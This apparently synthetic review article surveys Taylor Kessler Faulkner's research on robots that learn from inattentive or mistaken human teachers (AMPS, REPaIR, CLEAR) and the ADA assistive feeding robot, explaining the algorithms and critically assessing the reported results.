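# Taylor Kessler Faulkner: education, robot learning research and work at the University of Washington

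## Education and early research on robots that learn from people

Taylor A. Kessler Faulkner is a computer scientist who works on robots that learn from people, particularly people who make mistakes or stop paying attention. She holds a bachelor's degree in computer science from Denison University in Ohio and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Texas at Austin, according to her eScience Institute staff profile, *Taylor Kessler Faulkner*. She finished the doctorate in August 2022 and went to the University of Washington in Seattle as a postdoctoral fellow, according to her Talking Robotics seminar speaker page, also titled *Taylor Kessler Faulkner*. The university's Personal Robotics Lab lists her fellowship as 2022–2024 and her current position as lecturer there.

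At Denison she studied mathematics and music alongside computer science, according to Scott Thielman's *Robots at the Table*, a company blog post about one of her talks. Her first paper, "k-Regret Queries with Nonlinear Utilities", was about database queries rather than robots. It is the earliest entry in the online publication list *Taylor Kessler Faulkner* and appeared in 2015 in a database journal, the Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment. A k-regret query returns a small number, k, of items from a large database so that any user will find among them something nearly as good as their favourite in the whole collection, even though the system does not know that user's tastes. Nonlinear utilities are tastes that a weighted sum of an item's features cannot describe.

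In Austin she joined the Socially Intelligent Machines Lab of Andrea Thomaz, who had moved there from Georgia Tech in January 2016. Thomaz wants to build machines "that are intuitive for everyday people to teach", according to her profile at the university's electrical and computer engineering department. Machine learning makes assumptions about its data that fail when the data come from an average human teacher, according to the abstract of a Thomaz talk that Robohub published as *Robots Learning from Human Teachers* (2019). Kessler Faulkner made a similar point in the abstract of her 2023 talk *Robots Learning from Real People*, which says that people act in imperfect ways and often cannot give much input. She and Thomaz had already taken up this theme in a 2021 short paper, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers*.

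Elaine Schaertl Short was the other recurring co-author on the early papers. She was at UT Austin when the work began, and the slides for *Scalable Robot Autonomy through Remote Operator Assistance and Lifelong Learning*, a joint project by Niekum, Thomaz and colleagues, also list her there. By 2020 she had moved to Tufts University, but she continued to write with the Austin group.

### Rewards, feedback and Policy Shaping

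Suppose a robot has to learn to put clean cups away on a shelf. The *state* is the current situation, including where each cup and the gripper are. The robot picks an *action*, such as pushing a cup to the left, and a *reward function* assigns a number to that action in that state. It might give +100 when the last cup reaches its place, a heavy penalty for a cup on the floor, and −1 for every other move to discourage unnecessary moves. In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot learns by trial and error to get more reward, so the reward function defines the task.

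Q-learning, the RL method that most of these papers build on, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. The entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total reward the robot will receive if it takes that action in that state and acts well afterwards. After each move, the program adjusts the entry slightly towards the sum of the reward just received and the best Q-value in the new state, which is usually reduced a little because later reward counts for less. Over many attempts (*episodes*), the value of the final, successful move spreads back to the moves that led to it.

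The robot must also try actions that do not look best yet, or it will never find better ones. Kessler Faulkner's papers use Boltzmann exploration, which turns Q-values into probabilities:

$$\Pr\nolimits_q(a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}$$

A high τ makes the choice nearly random, and a low τ makes the robot stick to whatever has the highest Q-value.

The reward function for the cups is *sparse* because nearly all of its values are the same small penalty, and the informative ones come at the end of the task. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, the 2020 paper that introduced Kessler Faulkner's REPaIR algorithm, she, Short and Thomaz point out that people find such functions easy to write but robots learn from them slowly, since the big reward takes a long time to spread back through a large region of −1s. A teacher can help by giving feedback,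 which here means judging an action the robot has just taken as good or bad. Someone who says "good" when the cup moves towards the shelf gives the robot information about that push. Interactive RL learns from feedback or advice as well as from rewards.

One could add the feedback to the reward, but then the teacher is changing the task, and the robot may settle on different final behaviour. People are also poor at supplying rewards as numbers. Policy Shaping, which Shane Griffith, Thomaz and others introduced in 2013, leaves the rewards and Q-values alone and uses feedback only to change which actions the robot tries. For each action in each state the program keeps a tally *d*, the number of "good" marks minus the number of "bad" ones. It then computes the probability that the action is a good one, judging by feedback alone:

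$$\Pr\nolimits_c(a)=\frac{C^{d}}{C^{d}+(1-C)^{d}}$$

*C* is the trust parameter, the assumed chance that any one mark is right. If *C* = 0.8 and an action has two more "good" marks than "bad" (*d* = 2), the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If *C* = 0.5, the numerator is always half the denominator, so every action gets 0.5 whatever the teacher has clicked. If *C* is below 0.5, "good" marks make an action less likely.

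The last step multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products so that they add up to one. For example, the Q-values might give a probability of 0.7 to putting a cup in the drawer and 0.3 to putting it on the shelf, while the teacher has approved the shelf twice and never commented on the drawer. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 for the shelf and 0.7 × 0.5 for the drawer, and rescaling raises the shelf from 0.30 to about 0.45. One "bad" for the drawer would raise the shelf to about 0.67. Feedback therefore shifts the choice, but experience can still outweigh it. With C = 0.5, the second factor is the same for every action, so rescaling cancels it and leaves plain RL.

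The formula follows from Bayes' rule if every mark is an independent report with the same chance of being right. That is a strong assumption, because a teacher who does not understand how far a robot's arm can bend will make the same mistake every time the arm gets near its limit, and each repetition moves the probability towards the wrong answer. The designer also has to choose C before knowing how good the teacher is. The two attention papers below set it at 0.9.

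This form of Policy Shaping needs a table, so it only works with a countable set of states. In *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later replaced the tally with a neural network that learns from noisy feedback which actions are good.

### When the teacher looks away

Policy Shaping also assumes that somebody is watching, but nobody watches a household robot all day. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) imagine a robot that already has a decent way of putting cups away but keeps looking for a faster one. This is fine while a person is in the room, but the robot may well break a lot of glasses if it experiments alone.

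Their remedy, attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), makes the robot's choice of action depend on whether the teacher is watching. For each state, the robot keeps a list of the actions the teacher has seen there and a list of approved actions, meaning those with more "good" marks than "bad". While the teacher watches, the robot prefers an action the teacher has not yet seen in that state half the time, at random, and an approved one otherwise. When the teacher leaves, it takes only approved actions. It uses the Policy Shaping probabilities to choose among the eligible actions, and if there are none, it reverts to ordinary Policy Shaping over all its actions. As a result, the robot mostly tries new actions when someone can judge or stop them.

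This protection doesn't extend to states where nobody has approved an action, because the fallback rule lets an unwatched robot explore there as before. Kessler Faulkner and her co-authors suggested that a measure of similarity between actions might help. Six years later, Sarraf and Short took up the idea in *Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping* (2024), which presents two algorithms that look for actions similar to the approved ones.

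In Madrid in October 2018, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues presented AMPS, a method designed for teachers whose attention lapses. They had tested it on a simulated table, a grid of 6 by 8 squares, where the robot had to push a cup to a spot right at the edge. They chose that spot because the robot loses 125 points if the cup falls off, so a robot learning from rewards alone comes to avoid the edge, but a teacher can guide it back. The simulated teacher commented on 90% of moves while attentive and on none while inattentive. When the teacher was attentive for only two ten-episode sessions out of a hundred episodes, AMPS earned 44% more reward than ordinary Policy Shaping, measured as the area under the curve of reward per episode. The advantage was 26% when the teacher watched half the time and 6% when the teacher watched constantly.

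The trial with people is much weaker evidence. Fourteen participants supervised a real robot arm, but four were excluded because of robot or human error. Each of the remaining ten saw only one of the two algorithms. They clicked "Good" or "Bad" for ten episodes, sat behind a curtain for five, came back for four, and left the robot alone for the last. Over the twenty episodes, AMPS averaged −127 and Policy Shaping −181, a gap that chance alone could easily produce (p = 0.79). The team then saved what each robot had learned and continued the learning in simulation up to episode 150. AMPS again scored higher, 11,491 to 10,103, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.085). Kessler Faulkner and her co-authors also suggest that people might trust AMPS more because its results vary less. Its results did vary less in the simulated continuation, but in the live sessions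 their standard deviation was more than twice that of Policy Shaping (349 against 141).

In all of this work, the robot knew from a schedule when the teacher was watching, and the teacher never had to decide when to look. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (2019), by Kessler Faulkner and Gutierrez with Short, Thomaz and Guy Hoffman of Cornell University, addressed that decision. In the paper's example, a person watches the robot put away four cups in a row, then turns to the sink to wash up and misses its first attempt at a plate. The robot needed the person's attention more for the plate than for a fifth cup, from which it would have learned little.

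Active AMPS lets the robot call the teacher over when two conditions are met. A minimum number of actions must have passed since the last request, so that the person gets a break, and no action in the current state may have more "good" marks than "bad". The robot makes fewer requests as approvals accumulate, and in one training run it stopped making them after 73 actions.

The simulated task was to sort four cups by colour into two boxes and then declare the job finished. Averaged over 1,000 trials, Active AMPS scored 11% more than a version of AMPS that summoned the teacher at fixed intervals, and it used the teacher for about 19 actions compared with 185. Ordinary Policy Shaping scored lower than both and used the teacher for 203 actions, and Q-learning with no teacher scored lowest. The paper's abstract gives the 11% as a gain over AMPS, but the comparison was with the fixed-interval version,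 not with AMPS and a teacher who comes and goes as people do.

The human study did include the free-choice version. Twelve participants, in three rounds of about fifteen minutes, split their time between teaching a real robot to sort cups and copying lists of eight-letter words by hand. They wore a red jacket so that an overhead camera could tell whether they were standing at the robot's table. Each person tried all three methods:

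| Method | Who decides when the teacher watches | Actions with feedback (mean) | Words copied (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMPS | The teacher | 5.8 | 77 |
| AMPS at fixed intervals | A schedule | 4.0 | 120 |
| Active AMPS | The robot, when it lacks an approved action | 3.0 | 136 |

The differences in both columns are statistically significant. Some of the gain in words comes from the time saved, because each action took the robot over a minute and people who watched fewer actions had more time to write. Still, people who managed their own time copied far less, and there is no sign that their extra watching helped. When the researchers fed the results of each session into a simulation and let the robots continue without a teacher, all three methods scored about 761.

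That tie is weak evidence either way, because each robot learned for only twelve actions per round after 47 actions of initial training, which left little room for any method to do better than the others. Participants did not find Active AMPS significantly less annoying, though annoyance was low throughout. Five of the twelve wanted more than two buttons for teaching and asked for kinds of input that Policy Shaping cannot use, such as a scale from 1 to 3 or a way to stop a wrong move before the robot made it.

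The interest in long absences also had a practical source. Niekum, who researched robot learning in UT Austin's computer science department from 2015 to 2022, lists in his CV a National Science Foundation grant of about $1.4 million for teams of "always-on" robots in long-term use. Kessler Faulkner and her co-authors acknowledge that grant in both attention papers.

### Asking for help and acting as a teammate

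A robot's request for help does little good if the person misunderstands what the robot can do or what the task is. Kessler Faulkner, Niekum and Thomaz (2018) addressed this problem in a two-page conference paper, *Asking for Help Effectively via Modeling of Human Beliefs*. Their method uses data to estimate what people believe after hearing a given sentence about the task. It then assembles a set of sentences that should, on average, lead the listener to give useful help. Their example is a case where the robot needs help very different from what a person would expect, so a plain request would be most likely to fail. The paper reports no trial with participants, so it is best read as a proposal.

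Mai Lee Chang led a larger project in Thomaz's group that was also concerned with what people make of a robot's behaviour. In *TASC* (2020), Chang, Kessler Faulkner, Thomas Benjamin Wei, Short, Gokul Anandaraman and Thomaz wanted to make a robot that feels like a member of the team. They started from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that partners in a shared activity must respond to each other's intentions, be committed to the joint activity, and be willing to help each other.

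The Teammate Algorithm for Shared Cooperation turns each of these into a score for every action the robot might take. *Legibility* is the probability that an onlooker would guess the robot's goal from the action. *Effort* is the probability that the action would look like hard work. *Value* measures how far the action, together with the person's predicted next move, advances the team towards its goal. The robot takes the action with the highest weighted sum,

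$$w_L\cdot\text{legibility}+w_F\cdot\text{effort}+w_V\cdot\text{value},$$

where the three weights add up to one. The translation from Bratman is loose in places. Being committed to a joint activity and looking busy are different things, and the algorithm scores the second.

Chang and colleagues tested it in three online games with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, without a physical robot. In the first, a person and a simulated robot took turns steering a toy car across a grid to a goal that only the person knew. The team expected equal weights to do best. Among the 153 people whose data they analysed, equal weights did no better than value alone. A robot with most of its weight on legibility did clearly worse, with paths of about 50 moves compared with 35 to 37. This is unsurprising in hindsight, since the person already knew the goal.

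In the second game, the researchers reversed the roles, so that only the robot knew the goal and the person guessed it after every robot move. A legibility weight of 0.3 helped. The 34 participants in the analysis first guessed the goal correctly after an average of 1.5 robot moves, compared with 2.7 for the robot that used value alone, and the team's reward was the same. Twenty-six of them preferred the legible robot. "It even overshot the goal to make sure it was clear", one wrote approvingly, while another complained of wasted moves. Chang and colleagues also report greater confidence, but they measured how often people changed their confidence rating, which can stay steady even when confidence is low.

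In the last game, a person and a robot built towers from blocks while a meter showed how exhausted the person was. A robot that gave some weight to effort took on more of the heavy work. The meter ended at 59% on average, down from 65%, and the job took no longer. Participants did not rate this robot as significantly more hard-working, but they did rate it as more responsive to them, which is another of Bratman's three conditions. These results need some caution because the analysis kept only 28 of the 59 participants, in part because the researchers removed anyone who had made more than fourteen moves on a tower, enough to build it without the robot. Those may be the people for whom the teamwork had failed.

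The researchers chose the weights by hand for each game, and weights that worked in one game did not carry over to the next. They proposed using reinforcement learning so that a robot could find the right weights itself.

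## Learning from feedback that is sometimes wrong

In their 2020 paper on REPaIR, for the robotics conference ICRA, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues turned from absent teachers, the subject of the attention papers, to teachers who are present but give incorrect feedback.

Earlier methods mostly handled bad feedback with a single number, such as the fixed trust parameter of Policy Shaping. In TAMER+RL, a family of methods by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, all feedback loses influence as training goes on, whether it is good or bad. Both approaches are reasonable if errors are random, but Kessler Faulkner and colleagues argue that errors often depend on where the robot is and what it is doing. For example, a camera system may recognise cups well except where two stand close together. Its feedback on grasping would then be wrong in that part of the table and right everywhere else, which a single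 trust value cannot represent.

### How REPaIR works

The paper adds two functions to the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem. *F\**(*s*, *a*) is the correct feedback on action *a* in state *s*, meaning feedback that favours the actions that really do lead to the most reward. *F*(*s*, *a*) is the feedback the robot gets. A *corruption function* Γ turns the first into the second:

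$$F(s,a)=\Gamma(F^*(s,a))$$

Γ changes nothing if the teacher is perfect and flips every mark if the teacher has mixed up the two buttons. In the cases the paper is about, it flips the marks only in some states. The idea comes from Everitt and colleagues, who used a corruption function in 2017 to describe robots whose *rewards* are unreliable. REPaIR, short for Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources, is designed to estimate the inverse of Γ, so that the robot can recover the mark it should have received from the one it got.

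A robot cannot tell whether feedback is wrong without some other source of information. Everitt and colleagues had shown that an agent cannot recover from a corrupt reward signal if that signal is all it has, and the same is true of feedback. If a person approves every time the robot pushes a cup off the table, the robot cannot tell whether the person is mistaken or wants the cup on the floor. REPaIR therefore needs a correct reward function. An older method by Mohan Sridharan does not, but it has to store several policies learned from rewards as well as one learned from feedback, which takes a lot of memory when there are many states.

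The reward function can be sparse. Since single rewards then tell the robot very little, REPaIR judges feedback by the total for the whole episode:

1. During an episode, the robot records each state, the action it took there and the feedback it received. It also adds up its reward.
2. At the end, it goes through every recorded combination of state, action and feedback. If this episode's total is the highest so far for that combination, the robot stores it.
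3. It rescales the stored total to a number between 0 and 1, where 0 is the lowest total in storage and 1 the highest. For positive feedback, this number is the trust. For negative feedback, the trust is one minus this number.
4. It compares the trust with two thresholds. It keeps the feedback if the trust is at or above the upper one, inverts it if the trust is at or below the lower one, and discards it in between.

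In symbols, if *R*(*s*, *a*, *f*) is the stored total for feedback *f*, the trust in positive feedback is

$$t=\frac{R(s,a,f)-R_{\text{lowest}}}{R_{\text{highest}}-R_{\text{lowest}}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the highest stored total is 94 and the lowest is −100. The teacher has marked an action "bad", but the robot took it in its best episode. That episode's rescaled total is 1, so the trust in the mark is 0 and REPaIR changes it to "good". The teacher has also marked another action "good", and the best episode containing it scored 60, so the trust in that mark is 160/194, or about 0.82. Thresholds differ between learning methods, so the robot discards this second mark with 0.05 and 0.85, which the paper uses for a version of TAMER+RL called TAMER-P, but keeps it with 0.05 and 0.35, which the paper uses for Policy Shaping.

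The trust score is based on the idea that an action can't be catastrophic if it has occurred in one of the best episodes. This works for catastrophes but much less well for small mistakes. In the paper's simulated task, the robot must put four objects in one bin and two in another, and a perfect episode scores 94. A robot that puts a fifth object in the first bin and takes it out again can still score 92. The teacher is right to call the extra placement bad, but the trust in that feedback is only about 0.01 on the scale above, so REPaIR would invert it under both pairs of thresholds. The Q-values should correct this in time, since they reflect every wasted move.

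### What the simulations found

REPaIR filters feedback and needs a separate method to learn from it. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tried it with Policy Shaping and two versions of TAMER+RL. TAMER learns to predict a person's feedback and uses the prediction instead of a reward, while TAMER+RL uses both. In TAMER-P, the robot takes the action with the best predicted feedback with probability *p* and otherwise chooses as in ordinary RL. In TAMER-W, the robot adds the predicted feedback, multiplied by a weight *w*, to each action's Q-value and takes the action with the highest sum. All three methods meet REPaIR's requirement that the reward function stay unchanged.

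In the bin task, the robot could add one of sixteen objects, remove one or declare the job finished. It got +100 for finishing with the right contents, −10 for finishing with the wrong ones and −1 for every other move. A simulated critic gave feedback on its actions that was correct in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the states, which the researchers picked at random. Each run lasted 100 episodes, and the researchers averaged 30 runs for each kind of critic.

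With REPaIR, the trust parameter (*C*, *p* or *w*) was always 0.8. The researchers ran each method without REPaIR at ten trust settings, from almost none to almost complete, because a designer who doesn't know the teacher might choose any of them. The table gives the percentage of those ten settings that REPaIR significantly beat, tied with and lost to, in that order.

| States with correct feedback | TAMER-P | TAMER-W | Policy Shaping |
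|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 / 10 / 20 | 70 / 10 / 20 | 50 / 10 / 40 |
| 20% | 70 / 10 / 20 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 60 / 40 / 0 |
| 40% | 80 / 20 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 60 / 40 | 30 / 30 / 40 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| 80% | 0 / 60 / 40 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 100% | 30 / 20 / 50 | 10 / 30 / 60 | 60 / 10 / 30 |

The paper's main result is that REPaIR "matched or exceeded performance" in 83.33% of cases for both TAMER-P and TAMER-W, and in 100% for Policy Shaping. Each case is one row of the table, so 83.33% is five rows out of six. A row counts as a success if REPaIR beat or tied with more than half of the ten settings. For TAMER-P, the 60% and 80% rows both count as successes, although in each REPaIR beat no settings and lost to four.

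REPaIR fell short only when the two TAMER methods received perfect feedback, where it did worse than half or more of the settings. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a robot gets the full benefit of a perfect teacher by trusting it completely, so a filter can only reduce that benefit. They consider the loss acceptable given the gains with imperfect teachers.

The table counts all trust settings equally, so how fair the comparison is depends on how likely each setting is in practice. Half of the Policy Shaping settings put *C* below 0.5, so the robot takes "good" to mean bad. Few designers would choose that for a human teacher. These settings are easy to beat when the feedback is mostly right, but should be hard to beat when it is all wrong. The TAMER methods had little chance to recover from a bad teacher on their own because their trust setting fell by only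 0.01% per episode, so a setting of 0.8 was still about 0.79 at the end of the run.

Plain Q-learning ignores the teacher, so comparing REPaIR with it does not depend on trust settings. REPaIR with Policy Shaping or TAMER-W beat Q-learning when at least 60% of states got correct feedback, and REPaIR with TAMER-P did so at 80% and above. The paper reports no gain at 40% or below. In principle, a teacher who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because the robot can reverse all the feedback. REPaIR failed to exploit this, which suggests that it is better at limiting the damage from a bad teacher than at learning from one.

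### The test on a real arm

The physical test used a robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup by moving its gripper over a table divided into a 4 by 4 grid. The feedback came from a camera system, which approved a move if it brought the gripper closer to the cup and disapproved otherwise. In an initial check, the gripper hid the cup completely in 25% of the positions and partly in another 12.5%, so the errors depended on the state, as the paper describes. The reward was reliable because the gripper could detect that it was holding the cup when its fingers failed to close fully.

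Each method had five runs of 40 episodes. Policy Shaping with REPaIR had an average area under the curve of 1788.3, compared with 1680.2 for Policy Shaping alone with *C* = 0.8 and 1026.7 with *C* = 0.2. The differences are not significant (p = 0.44), and five runs per method were almost certainly too few to establish which method is better. The test does show that the filter runs on a real robot with a real, faulty sensor.

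In all of these experiments, the feedback came from a camera or from a program with randomly placed errors, not from people. Kessler Faulkner and her co-authors cite human misunderstandings as a motivation for REPaIR, but human errors could be harder to handle, for instance because people change their minds about the same action.

REPaIR also requires the designer to choose thresholds in advance. For Policy Shaping, these were 0.05 and 0.35 in the simulation but 0 and 0.95 on the arm. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues say the thresholds depend on the task and the learning method, not on the quality of the teacher, which nobody knows beforehand. This is an advantage, but someone still has to find good thresholds for every new task. Finally, REPaIR looks up each state in a table, so it has no information about a state it has never visited. The researchers suggest extending it to continuous states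 and applying what it has learned about errors to similar situations.

### Continuous states, and then people

Wei and colleagues took up continuous states in 2021, but for Policy Shaping rather than REPaIR. In their method, Deep Policy Shaping, the neural network that replaces the tally of marks estimates the probability *y* that an action is good, including in states where nobody has commented. The network learns from a formula for how likely a "good" mark is:

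$$\Pr(\text{"good"})=C\,y+(1-C)(1-y)$$

If *C* is 0.75, even an action that is certainly good gets a "good" mark only three times in four, so a single "bad" does not change the estimate much. The robot combines this estimate with its RL probabilities as in ordinary Policy Shaping, but the feedback's influence fades over time in case the network has memorized some of the errors.

The test used a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target, and a separate, pretrained network provided the feedback. Averaged over 100 random settings of the learning parameters, Deep Policy Shaping scored 16% more than RL alone when the feedback was perfect. With 75% of the feedback correct, the gain was about 4% and no longer significant (p = 0.068), and with 60% correct there was no gain. Tuning helped at 75%, where the best of ten settings beat both RL alone and a rival method based on TAMER in the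 longer workshop version by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*.

On faulty feedback, though, this is a step back from REPaIR. The errors were spread evenly over all states and actions, and Wei and colleagues set *C* to the teacher's true accuracy. They acknowledge that nobody knows this accuracy in practice, and they leave the case where *C* doesn't match it to future work.

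The short paper on imperfect teachers from the same year brings together the two strands of Kessler Faulkner's doctoral research. In the abstract, Thomaz and Kessler Faulkner describe two ways human teachers fall short, by having short attention spans and by misunderstanding the task, with separate algorithms for each, though real teachers presumably do both at once.

Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz first used human feedback in this line of work in *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback*, published at ICRA in London in 2023. Like REPaIR, their algorithm CLEAR (Classification for Learning Erroneous Assessments using Rewards) filters feedback before the learning algorithm uses it, relies on a reward from the environment and needs no prior model of the teacher. It classifies feedback as correct or incorrect using the learning curve, the record of how the robot's reward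 changes during training.

In a study with people, CLEAR raised the share of correct feedback from 57.5% to 65%. The 57.5% may be the more important figure, because it is only slightly better than chance and the attention papers had used a trust parameter of 0.9, which corresponds to 90% of feedback being correct.

An improvement of 7.5 points could save a lot of teaching. Suppose a robot uses Policy Shaping, knows the true accuracy of its feedback and meets only random errors. To be 90% sure that an action is good, it needs eight more "good" marks than "bad" at 57.5% accuracy, but only four more at 65%. A good action would take about 53 marks on average to reach that lead at 57.5%, and about 13 at 65%. Human errors are unlikely to be purely random, so the real saving may be smaller. Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz also report that CLEAR matched or outperformed RL without a teacher in every case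 they tested. That is a modest standard, but the simulated results for REPaIR and Deep Policy Shaping show that it is not easy to meet when the feedback is poor.

### How others have handled faulty feedback

Any method for correcting a teacher's feedback needs something to check it against. Kessler Faulkner's filters use the reward function, and researchers who want to work without a reward function need a substitute.

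Watson (2023), in *The BASIL technique*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Kentucky, instead assumes that each piece of feedback is an honest evaluation of the action plus a random bias, typically drawn from a normal distribution whose parameters the robot does not know. A teacher who marks everything a little too harshly would fit this well. Like REPaIR, BASIL aims to learn from a teacher of unknown quality, but it models the bias with a general distribution, while REPaIR looks for particular states and actions where the teacher goes wrong. Watson tested BASIL with both human and simulated trainers. It learned quickly under normally distributed bias and showed some resistance to other distortions.

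In *CANOR COACH*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Li (2024) studied how to clean up noisy feedback with different amounts of prior knowledge. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) describes one such method in detail. The robot has no access to the reward function. It gets a small set of feedback known to be correct, a few dozen examples in the simplest task, and uses it to train a classifier that predicts what the teacher should say. When new feedback arrives, the robot keeps the marks that best fit the classifier's predictions and flips the ones that fit worst.

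With this method, simulated agents learned even when up to 40% of the feedback was wrong, although at that level they fell short of the success threshold in the hardest of three tasks, landing a spacecraft. The method makes stronger assumptions about errors than REPaIR does, namely that every mark has the same chance of being wrong and that the designer knows that chance. The teacher was again a program. When Li and colleagues removed the guarantee that the initial examples were correct, the method still worked with 10 or 20% of the marks wrong but got worse at 30%. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier work on learning from feedback explicitly tries to detect and correct errors, but REPaIR had done both in 2020.

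Some of the recent literature does refer to Kessler Faulkner's work. *InterPReT* (2026), which is about robots that learn by imitating laypeople, cites both the 2021 paper on imperfect teachers and the CLEAR paper. The closest recent parallel to REPaIR, however, seems to have arisen independently. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, also keep, ignore or invert feedback, but they do not discuss REPaIR in their review of related work. Their robot learns from several experts, each of whom compares pairs of attempts at a task. It learns a reward function *R* from the comparisons and, at the same time, a trust value α for each expert. The probability that an expert prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 is

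$$\sigma\big(\alpha\,(R_1-R_2)\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A positive α means the expert tends to prefer the better attempt, an α near zero means the choices are uninformative, and a negative α means the expert prefers the worse one, so the robot can learn from the reverse of what that expert says.

The formula has the problem that Everitt and colleagues had identified. If every reward and every α changes sign, the probabilities stay the same, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether the robot has learned the task or its opposite. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. Under that condition, the method found the right direction in about 99% of their synthetic tests. The method also gives each expert a single level of trust, so it cannot represent someone who is right about most of the task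 but wrong near the limits of the arm. REPaIR can represent such an expert, and it can work with a single teacher.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) reject relying on the majority of evaluators, because most may be sycophantic or lazy. They instead judge evaluators by a sparse set of safety axioms, which is similar to checking plentiful feedback against a sparse reward.

The assumption that the reward is correct is hardest to justify when a machine decides whether the task has succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) is about software agents that operate a computer while an automated evaluator decides from images whether they have completed the task. The evaluator's decision is the reward, and it is sometimes wrong, so REPaIR would have nothing reliable to compare it with. The paper builds on 2020 work by Wang and colleagues, who showed that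 an agent can still learn the best behaviour from corrupted rewards if it has an estimate of how often each reward value is mistaken for another.

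## Postdoctoral work on a robot that helps people eat

When Kessler Faulkner joined the Personal Robotics Lab in 2022, the lab had been working on robot feeding for most of a decade. Siddhartha Srinivasa founded it to get robots to handle objects in cluttered, uncertain surroundings near people. The lab's first breakthrough in feeding came at Carnegie Mellon University, where a robot arm fed someone a marshmallow on a fork, according to the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). Later versions could feed people fruit salad, and then almost anything a fork can pick up. The current system is called ADA (Assistive Dexterous Arm).

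About 1.8 million people in the United States needed help with eating in 2010. Most of ADA's testers have had spinal cord injuries, and some have had conditions that weaken the muscles or stiffen the joints. Being fed by someone else can make people feel rushed or like a burden. Tyler Schrenk, who was paralysed in all four limbs and helped design the system, let only his mother feed him for a long time. He told the researchers that with a robot, "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge".

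Before a meal with ADA, somebody cuts the food into bite-sized pieces. The user opens a web app on their own phone, tablet or laptop and selects a piece of food in the live video from a camera on the robot's wrist. An image model generates three possible outlines of the piece, and the user picks one. The arm skewers the food, lifts it to a resting position and waits. When the user is ready, the arm moves to where its camera can see their face, brings the fork towards their mouth in a straight line and stops just short of it. The user leans forward, takes the bite and sends the arm back. The app can start some of these steps automatically, but the user can pause or reverse the robot at any stage.

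### Eleven ways to use a fork

Foods behave differently under a fork. Gelatin slips off the tines, and a spinach leaf lies too flat to pierce. Food is also hard to simulate, and collecting real examples of every way to pick up every food would take far too long. In *Towards General Single-Utensil Food Acquisition with Human-Informed Actions*, Ethan Gordon, Amal Nanavati and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that a few movements would be enough for nearly all foods. Gordon and Nanavati, then doctoral students in the lab, are the first two authors, and Kessler Faulkner is the fifth of six.

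The researchers chose the foods with the help of a man with quadriplegia, whose caregiver photographed everything he ate for a week. Nine people without disabilities then fed thirteen kinds of food, including pizza, instant noodles and rice with beans, to a mechanical mouth. A motion capture system tracked the fork, a sensor measured the forces on it, and a depth camera filmed the plate.

The team described each bite with 26 numbers that a robot could turn into a movement. These cover the approach (the fork's tilt, direction and target), the grasp (how the fork moves and turns inside the food) and the extraction (how it moves on the way out). They include force limits at which the robot stops pushing.

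After the team had removed faulty recordings, 407 bites remained. To reduce these to a short list, the researchers used *k*-medoids clustering, which picks *k* of the recorded bites as representatives and tries to make the total distance from each bite to its nearest representative as small as possible:

$$\min_{m_1,\dots,m_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{407}\ \min_{j}\ d(x_i,m_j)$$

Here *x* is a recorded bite, *m* is a representative, and *d* is the distance between their lists of numbers. Adding representatives generally reduces the total, so the team stopped at eleven, when adding another brought little improvement. Each representative is one real bite rather than an average of several, and the set includes recognisable human habits such as wiggling the fork inside the food. The team made small adjustments for the robot, such as removing rotations of 3 degrees or less.

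The robot then tried these eleven actions, and three skewering movements from earlier research, ten times each on fourteen foods. The 1,960 attempts took about 33 hours. With the best of the eleven actions for each food, the robot succeeded 94.6% of the time. Its success rate was at least 90% on thirteen foods and 70% on single spinach leaves. With the older movements, it could not pick up spinach or gelatin at all and succeeded 60 to 70% of the time on sandwiches, fries, noodles and rice.

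The 94.6% is probably a little too high, because the team used the same ten attempts per action both to pick the best action for each food and to measure its success. An action that really works 80% of the time has a 38% chance of succeeding in nine or ten of ten attempts. With three such actions, the chance that at least one does so is about 76%. The older set had fewer candidate actions, so there was less opportunity for luck, although luck can't explain the results for gelatin and spinach. For rice and noodles, success required only 200 milligrams, which is about fifteen grains of rice or one noodle. The researchers also marked the food's position by hand and always laid it in the same direction.

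Nobody at home will run over a hundred test bites for each new food, so the robot has to learn while the person eats. Gordon and colleagues treat this as a *contextual bandit*, a simpler relative of the reinforcement learning in Kessler Faulkner's doctoral work. Each attempt succeeds or fails at once and has no effect on the next one. The robot gives every action a score and takes the highest. In its standard form, the score is

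$$\text{score}(a)=\hat\theta_a\cdot x+\alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A_a^{-1}x}$$

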